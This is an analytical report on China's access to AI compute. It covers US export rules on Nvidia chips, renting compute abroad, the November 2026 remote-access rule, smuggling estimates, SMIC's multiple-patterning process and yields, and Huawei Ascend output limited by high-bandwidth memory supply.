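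The current limits for sales to China come from the US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. BIS considers applications case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review, but its newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits and face a presumption of denial, so BIS will normally refuse applications to sell them.

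An exporter applying for the licence must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of that chip's US sales. The buyer must keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users headquartered in China. An independent American laboratory tests samples in the United States before export. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

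### The H200 episode

The H200s that President Trump cleared for sale to China in December 2025 come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan but have to pass through the United States for testing, and the US government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they enter. If a chip is worth $25,000, the tariff is $6,250.

The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers. If each bought the reported maximum of 100,000 chips, the total would be one million, which matches IFP's estimate. On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the quantity shipped was still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing issued its first import licences in August.

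Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

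Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Hong Kong would be a convenient place to hold them, since US export rules treat it as part of China but Beijing's limits apply to the mainland. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at $25,000 each the chips would cost $15 billion, six times the quarter's sales. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of them, or the figure may be too high.

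### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy. The law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that position in 2014. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that Chinese-headquartered companies needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. ByteDance could therefore rent a cluster in Malaysia from a Malaysian company, but would have needed a licence to buy the same cluster and install it there.

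ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). The chips would be housed in about 500 computing systems, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. Since a B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, the cluster would provide some 90,000 H100-equivalents, more than 60 per cent of what Grok 4 needed.

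ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a 90 per cent range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million, because cloud providers don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. Even when a data centre is known, it can be unclear who owns its chips. *DayOne Nusajaya*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory, puts one site in Johor, Malaysia, at 584,000 H100-equivalents but lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

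TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in Singapore and Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that machines outside China can support large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with China, but this seems mistaken. During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, so their distance from the researchers matters little once the training data has arrived.

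### The remote-access rule

BIS released an interim final rule against this practice on 16 November 2026. Such a rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. That limit equals about 760 H100s, less than a fifth of what Qwen3-Max needed. ByteDance would exceed it with five of the 500 systems planned in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, even if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. The rule exempts recommendation systems for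 online shops and social media, which is useful to ByteDance and Alibaba but does not help a frontier laboratory.

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. Customers with US headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Data centres that serve companies from the embargoed countries must identify their end users.

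The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government published it in the Federal Register, according to a briefing by Morrison Foerster. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Earlier press accounts differed on the timing. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported that the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay. Comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027.

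Operators that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that plans to expand with Nvidia chips, but weaker for one that already has all the machines it wants. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to apply to data centres inside the United States.

### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling overlap but are very uncertain. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and places about 480,000 of them in 2025. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from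 the CNAS model, so the estimates are not independent.

Publicly alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of the total: an American criminal case over servers made by Supermicro, and the investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore.

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them went to China.

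The Commerce Department opened its investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the US Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about where servers were going, and Malaysia is looking into whether companies re-exported chips. Megaspeed rents computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, so its large purchases alone are not evidence of smuggling.

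Trade records provide a separate check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but a gap this large makes the very low estimates less likely.

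### How much each channel supplied

The H20 was the main legal import in 2025. If sales had been even from early 2024 until April 2025, about a quarter of the chips, or 55,000 H100-equivalents, would have been sold in 2025. Total legal imports that year could be closer to 100,000, because AMD also sold some chips and H20 sales may have been rising. In 2026, almost all known legal sales came in the three months to October.

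Smuggling in 2026 is harder to estimate. Investigators disrupted several large operations, so a reasonable assumption is 50–100% of Epoch AI's 2025 figure. Rented capacity was probably near the bottom of ChinaTalk's range in 2025, when operators were still building many of the sites.

| H100-equivalents | 2025 | 2026 | Possible in 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal sales to China | 50,000–100,000 | 80,000–100,000 | 0–600,000 |
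| Smuggled chips | about 480,000 | 240,000–480,000 | 120,000–480,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | about 600,000 | about 1 million | 0–1 million |

The first two rows count chips acquired in each year, while the third counts capacity in use, so adding all three would be misleading. For 2027, legal supply depends mostly on the chips reportedly in Hong Kong, and rented capacity depends on how many operators get licences or ignore the deadline. The lower smuggling figure assumes that tighter controls in Southeast Asia cut smuggling to a quarter of its 2025 level.

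### What a state programme could use

The H200s in Hong Kong would be the most useful, if there are really 600,000 of them. They would cost about 102 billion yuan, a quarter of a year's spending in the hypothetical programme of 400 billion yuan a year, and would be enough for four clusters the size Grok 4 needed. Beijing could admit them by changing its import policy. But the American licences name the buyers and require a list of remote users, so a state laboratory would probably have to work through ByteDance, Tencent or another approved company, and BIS could object if it found out.

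Beijing could also borrow American chips that companies already have in China. ChinaTalk estimates legal purchases since 2020 at about 460,000 H100-equivalents. H20s make up nearly half of that total, and much of the rest is several years old and spread among many owners. These chips would be more useful for serving models and running small experiments than for one large training run.

Smuggled chips are often newer and faster than those sold legally to China. Selling them is not illegal in China, but Nvidia won't service them, and ChinaTalk questions how well they would work in large clusters. A programme that needs tens of thousands of matching chips by a fixed date can't rely on smugglers to deliver them.

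Data centres rented abroad are a poor choice for secret work, because they are under foreign law and a foreign government can shut them down. They could still help a state programme indirectly, because when ByteDance trains a model in Malaysia, it leaves more machines free in China for the state to rent. The November rule could therefore reduce the number of machines available to a state programme even if the programme never used a foreign data centre.

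Beijing's preference for domestic chips is one reason Chinese companies look for Nvidia chips abroad, according to Asia Times. A state programme would probably follow that policy more closely than a private company would, and treat American chips as a temporary supplement.

### Faster substitution or less computing

Critics of the controls argue that they create customers for China's own chip industry, because companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Huawei can then spend the revenue on better chips and learn from its customers' problems. The timing is consistent with this argument, since Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C went into production in early 2024, after the controls had tightened. ChinaTalk estimates that China has since acquired about 1.25 million of them. Domestic chips of all kinds now provide about half of the computing inside China.

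However, Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips when it set up the Big Fund in 2014, eight years before the first of these controls. It has also restricted imports of the H20 and H200 since Washington agreed to sell them, so substitution evidently continues when the controls loosen. Critics of the controls can reply that Beijing learned from them not to rely on American suppliers, and that this is hard to undo. The sales figures can't show how much of the growth in domestic chips would have happened without the controls.

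Supporters of the controls point to China's small share of total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which also suggests a shortage, because buyers would not pay that much if domestic chips were a good substitute.

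The controls explain only part of the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even in an open market. If the report about Hong Kong is right, Beijing also kept out several times as many chips in 2026 as Nvidia sold. Chinese companies also get around the controls with smuggled and rented chips, which make up just over half of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks they can use. But according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, smuggling alone is unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to close the gap with the largest American cloud companies.

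Both arguments can be right because they concern different periods. A protected home market may give China a stronger chip industry in the 2030s, but a programme that started in 2027 would have to use the chips available then. Separate American controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit how quickly Chinese factories can make more. Epoch AI expects that, without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

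## Making processor chips without the most advanced lithography

If a state programme can't rely on American chips, it needs Chinese factories to make its processors. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, handles most of that production. SMIC's machines are older than those TSMC uses to make Nvidia's chips, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area.

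### How a factory prints a processor

A processor contains billions of tiny switches called transistors. A factory builds them in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, and washes part of the film away. It then etches the pattern into the material underneath and often fills the gaps with metal. After dozens of layers and several months, it cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies.

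In lithography, the wavelength of the light limits how fine a chip's pattern can be. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm), with a film of water under the lens to sharpen the image. In one exposure they can print lines about 80 nm apart. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and can print lines less than half as far apart. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept it from shipping any to China.

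SMIC gets around the limit by turning each printed line into several. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, worked out the method by cutting open a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. To make the fins, the thin ridges that carry current through the transistors, SMIC appears to start with temporary lines 128 nm apart. It coats the lines with another material, etches that material away except on their sides, and removes the lines. This leaves two strips per original line, 64 nm apart. Repeating the process leaves four, 32 nm apart. SMIC appears to use this quadruple patterning for the finest wires too, and double patterning for the next two layers of wiring.

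The process is called N+3 and is SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process. Names such as "7 nm" now identify a generation of technology and don't match any measurement on the chip, so density is a better comparison:

| Process | Status | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---:|
| TSMC N6 | In production for several years | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | In production | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 | Projected, around 2028 | 138 |
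| SMIC N+5 | Projected, later | 164 |
| TSMC N3P | Used for Nvidia's Rubin chips | 224 |

Ahmad and Wagner, who made the two projections, think N+4 would need quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. TSMC is also advancing, and Epoch AI expects it to keep a roughly twofold lead in density through 2030.

### What the extra steps cost

Multiple patterning adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, and usually more exposures to cut the strips to length. The extra exposures take up machine time. If a machine can make 100,000 exposures a month, it can handle 2,500 wafers that need 40 exposures each, but only about 1,670 that need 60.

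More steps also mean more defects. Each new pattern has to line up with the ones below it to within a few nanometres, and small errors add up. If 100 extra steps each ruined 0.2 per cent of the chips, they would ruin about 18 per cent in total.

Chips with equal transistor density can still differ in performance. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power processor core did 20 per cent more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while using 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. Some of this gap comes from Apple's better design and the rest from TSMC's newer process.

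### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple formula for it is Y = exp(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. A larger chip is more likely to contain a fatal defect, so yield falls quickly as area grows.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² phone processor and an assumed yield of 70 per cent. That implies 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, or about one for every 384 mm². At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800 mm² chips would work. The table applies the formula to other sizes and to two other assumed yields:

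| Chip area | If 50% of phone chips work | If 70% work | If 90% work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 137 mm² | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 400 mm² | 13% | 35% | 74% |
| 665 mm² | 3% | 18% | 60% |
| 800 mm² | 2% | 12% | 54% |

Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. For the Ascend 950, its 2026 model, Huawei reduced the dies to about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, because TSMC had made many of the earlier dies and Huawei now depends much more on SMIC.

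A wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. In the 70 per cent case, about 14 of the larger dies would work, enough for seven 910Cs, compared with about 50 of the smaller ones, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. The smaller design would therefore yield more than twice as much working silicon per wafer.

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of SMIC's yields. Real defects tend to cluster, which spares some large chips, and designers can often disable the damaged part of a chip and use the rest.

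Reuters reported in November 2024 that about 20 per cent of SMIC's 910Cs worked, and the Financial Times put the figure at nearly 40 per cent in February 2025. If these figures are for single dies of 665 mm², the Reuters figure is close to the 70 per cent case, and the Financial Times figure implies that about 83 per cent of phone chips and 58 per cent of 400 mm² dies would work.

Both reports concern N+2, the process before N+3. In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, still called SMIC's 7 nm yields "poor". N+3 is newer and harder to make, so its yields may have started lower. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart for clients, argued in March that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre processors.

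Yet according to Epoch AI, Huawei was already mass-producing the first version of the Ascend 950 on N+3 by then. Huawei may be able to tolerate a yield that would ruin an ordinary chip company, because the processor dies are a small part of an accelerator's cost. If a wafer costs an assumed $10,000 and produces 25 working pairs of dies, each pair costs $400. If the yield fell to 13 per cent, each pair would cost about $1,100, still a small share of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the better version of the chip. The bigger problem with low yield is that it uses up wafers, which can't be replaced quickly even with more money.

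### How many advanced wafers China can make

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ widely:

| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei | February 2026 | Chinese output of "relatively advanced" chips, including 7 nm | Under 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |
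| UBS | Early 2026 | Several "advanced" factories, possibly including 22 nm and 28 nm lines | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 |

TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports the Nikkei figures and a goal of another 500,000 wafers by 2030. Tom's Hardware takes the UBS estimate to include less advanced production lines, which would leave well under 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm in 2025.

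Some of the gap may arise because Patel and colleagues estimated what SMIC's equipment could produce, while Nikkei reported actual output. But SMIC seems unlikely to have many idle machines, because it ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), although that figure includes its older processes. The newer estimates suggest that the forecast of 60,000 for 2026 was too high, and 20,000 to 40,000 is a more cautious assumption.

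Other factories are starting to produce chips alongside SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, because the government told it to. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that Hua Hong is expected to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

Huawei is building its own plants through a network of affiliated companies. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cited reports that these plants could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. That forecast now looks too optimistic, since Tom's Hardware described two of the affiliates, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, as still building pilot lines and development capacity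 in February.

### Why wafers were not the tightest limit in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, 1.07 million of them 950s and the rest 910Cs. In the 70 per cent case, making them would require about 9,000 wafers a month, before any losses in packaging. Even Nikkei's low estimate would probably be enough. Some of the 910Cs may also contain leftover dies from TSMC; according to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies in violation of export controls.

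High-bandwidth memory was scarcer than processor dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei had the memory to finish. They also note that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on this memory, but did not ask for lithography machines or renewed access to TSMC.

In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design ability. This is compatible with a memory shortage. Fifteen companies want the same wafers, and a small designer may get none even when Huawei has enough wafers. Phone processors and other chips that don't need high-bandwidth memory also take up this capacity.

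Wafers could become the main constraint as memory supply improves. Huawei has brought its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). Epoch AI expects the 960 to be made on the N+3 process again, so most of its planned doubling in performance would have to come from larger dies or more of them. If each accelerator needs twice as much silicon, the same number of wafers will yield at most half as many accelerators.

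There are enough wafers for a single large cluster. An Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so matching the 145,000 H100s that Grok 4 needed would take about 290,000 Ascend 950s. That is about 12,000 wafers in the 70 per cent case, or less than a month of production at 20,000 a month. The state could obtain them by giving its programme priority at SMIC, which would leave fewer wafers for phone makers and other AI companies.

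### Controls on chipmaking tools

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but their rules don't fully match. Patel and colleagues found that Dutch and Japanese controls often followed American ones by six months or never came, which gave Chinese factories time to stockpile. ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 immersion machines to some SMIC plants, even though the machines can make 7 nm chips. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

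The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would close some of these gaps. It would ban sales of immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and two Chinese memory makers, and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* reports that in late November the bill was still a proposal and the Dutch government was resisting it.

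The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold. Because every advanced Chinese chip depends on ASML's machines, a service ban could reduce China's current wafer output, whereas a sales ban would limit its growth. Chinese factories have been preparing by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

### Building lithography machines at home

Chinese suppliers provided 35 per cent of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. Their share passed 40 per cent in etching and in depositing thin films, but was only 18 per cent in lithography, where they mostly sold machines for older chips and packaging. Since the end of 2025, factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

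A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has started making immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML typically installs about 130 a year. Aishengna's machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multiple patterning. The first ones will go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for testing. The machines still contain important Japanese parts, and late deliveries of those parts have held back production.

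Even 20 machines could make a difference if they worked reliably. Suppose each exposed 100 wafers an hour, less than a third of the speed of ASML's best, and ran 70 per cent of the time. If an advanced wafer needed 60 immersion exposures, the 20 machines could support about 17,000 wafers a month, close to Nikkei's figure for total current output. But the company has published no figures for speed or accuracy, and Chinese factories have not yet shown that they can use the machines in volume production.

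EUV is much harder. ASML's machines produce the light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. According to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, the mirrors must be so smooth that if one were the size of the Earth, its biggest bump would be no larger than a toy car. ASML buys some of these mirrors from a single supplier, Germany's Zeiss, and Chinese companies have reportedly not matched their quality.

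In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen earlier that year. Huawei coordinates the project, which involves more than 3,000 researchers. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips, and by August 2026 it had still not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing wants chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

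The latest public advance came in October 2026, when a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source is still three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, one-fortieth of the roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines, and weaker light makes each exposure take longer. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts.

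Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, noted that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and can use prototypes to attract funding. Reuters's sources know the secret project better than outside academics do, but their 2030 estimate is for working chips, not large-scale production. A programme starting in 2027 should expect to use chips made with DUV lithography for at least its first several years.

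### Stacking logic from 2030

Huawei also plans to split a processor's circuits between two stacked dies, joined face to face through dense copper contacts, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The stack holds more transistors in the same area, and some signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the chip. SMIC can do this without printing finer patterns, although each processor uses more silicon.

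Huawei is starting with phones. It reports 54 per cent higher density, 41 per cent lower power use and a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed for its first folded Kirin chip, in 2026. Epoch AI expects the first folded accelerator, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031, but that counts the transistors in every layer. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, counted the same way, Huawei would reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, while AMD's MI450X, a stacked American chip, would already have 460 million in 2026.

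Yield is a greater problem for accelerators than for phone chips. If a factory bonds two whole wafers before testing them, both dies in a stack have to work. If 70 per cent of the phone-sized dies on each wafer work, 49 per cent of the stacks would work, but only about 12 per cent would if the dies were 400 mm². The factory can avoid this by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but it must then position each die separately. Either way, bonding causes further losses, and an accelerator produces hundreds of watts of heat that has to escape through the stack.

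China has some advantages in this work. Its packaging companies are experienced, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in a similar way. Export controls do not cover most of the bonding tools, although the United States restricts some equipment that Huawei would need for three or more layers. However, Nvidia plans to stack its processors in 2028, using a much denser TSMC process, so Huawei's first folded Ascend would probably arrive two years after a stronger competitor.

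## High-bandwidth memory and total accelerator output

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many processor dies Huawei can turn into finished accelerators. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the world's HBM, and US rules stop them from selling it to China. Chinese accelerator output therefore depends on a shrinking stockpile, smuggled parts and domestic suppliers that are still learning to make HBM.

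### Why AI chips need stacked memory

HBM is made from DRAM, the type of chip that computers use as working memory. The manufacturer etches tiny holes through each DRAM die, fills them with copper, and grinds the silicon to about a twentieth of a millimetre. It then bonds eight or twelve dies into a stack. The stacks sit next to the processor on a piece of silicon whose thousands of short wires carry far more data than the connections on a circuit board.

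Memory speed matters most when a model is generating text, because the chip has to read all the weights in use to produce each token, a short piece of text. If a model uses 80 billion weights of one byte each, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which can read 4 terabytes a second, takes 20 milliseconds to read them. The arithmetic takes only about 0.16 milliseconds, so the processor is idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

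The chip can read the weights once to write a token for each of many users, but it would need about 125 users to stay busy. With the slower memory of the Ascend 950PR, at 1.6 terabytes a second, it would need more than 300. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading users' prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth because the chip can process all the tokens together.

Training also processes many tokens at once, but developers now do much of it by having a model write long answers and rewarding the good ones, which makes training depend on fast memory too. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for this kind of training and for serving models on a large scale.

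### The stockpile runs down

On 2 December 2024, the US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM sales to China and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues, and the total Chinese stockpile reached 13 million. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million.

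Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stockpile, or about 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million, including memory lost in faulty packages. That would leave 45 million at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because Huawei probably used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025. It expects Huawei to use up the rest of the stockpile in 2026.

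Smuggling continues, but nobody knows how much memory it supplies. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, but the steep price rise suggests that smugglers can't meet demand.

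The shortage has made Chinese accelerators much more expensive. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for an Ascend 950DT in September, up 20 to 50 per cent from two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000. One H100-equivalent takes two of these chips and so costs about $74,000, roughly three times the price of an Nvidia H200.

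### CXMT's slow start

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), based in Hefei, is China's largest DRAM maker and the fourth largest in the world. State investors will hold more than 30 per cent of it even after its stock market listing. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a study by SemiAnalysis, estimate how many wafers it can process each month:

| End of year | All DRAM wafers a month | HBM wafers a month |
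|---|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

Most of these wafers would not become usable HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that 35 per cent of CXMT's dies for HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, pass their tests and that 70 per cent of eight-layer stacks survive assembly, for a combined yield of about 25 per cent. Taller stacks are harder to make because one bad layer can ruin all the others. At the same failure rate per layer, only about 59 per cent of twelve-layer stacks would survive.

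If a wafer holds 500 memory dies, it has enough for 62 eight-layer stacks. At a yield of 25 per cent, about 16 of those stacks would work, enough for four Ascend 950DTs. CXMT's 30,000 wafers a month would then support around 120,000 accelerators a month. But CXMT reaches that rate only at the end of 2026, and Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished accelerator, so most of the benefit would come in 2027.

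More recent reports are mixed. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put the yield at 20 to 30 per cent, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of its sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT planned to start limited production within two months. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

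CXMT also has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly. Ordinary DRAM is in short supply worldwide, earns higher margins than CXMT's HBM and yields more than three times as much memory per wafer. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the company's plans for spending the proceeds of its 29.5 billion yuan share sale. Their forecast already assumes that the government will push CXMT to make more HBM.

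The state could afford to move more of CXMT's capacity to HBM. CXMT had revenue of $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $9,000 per wafer. At those prices, moving another 70,000 wafers a month from ordinary DRAM to HBM would cost it about 50 billion yuan a year in lost sales, an eighth of the hypothetical 400 billion yuan programme. HBM sales would recover some of that. Prices have risen since, so the cost would now be higher, but money would still be less of a problem than equipment and yield. CXMT needs extra tools to make the vertical connections, and it can't buy SK Hynix's manufacturing experience.

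### Epoch AI's model of 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by asking how many accelerators each source of memory could support. The last column splits its total according to the chips' ratings:

| Chip and memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ascend 950PR with slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C with stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
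| Ascend 950DT with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output would reach only 6 per cent of that.

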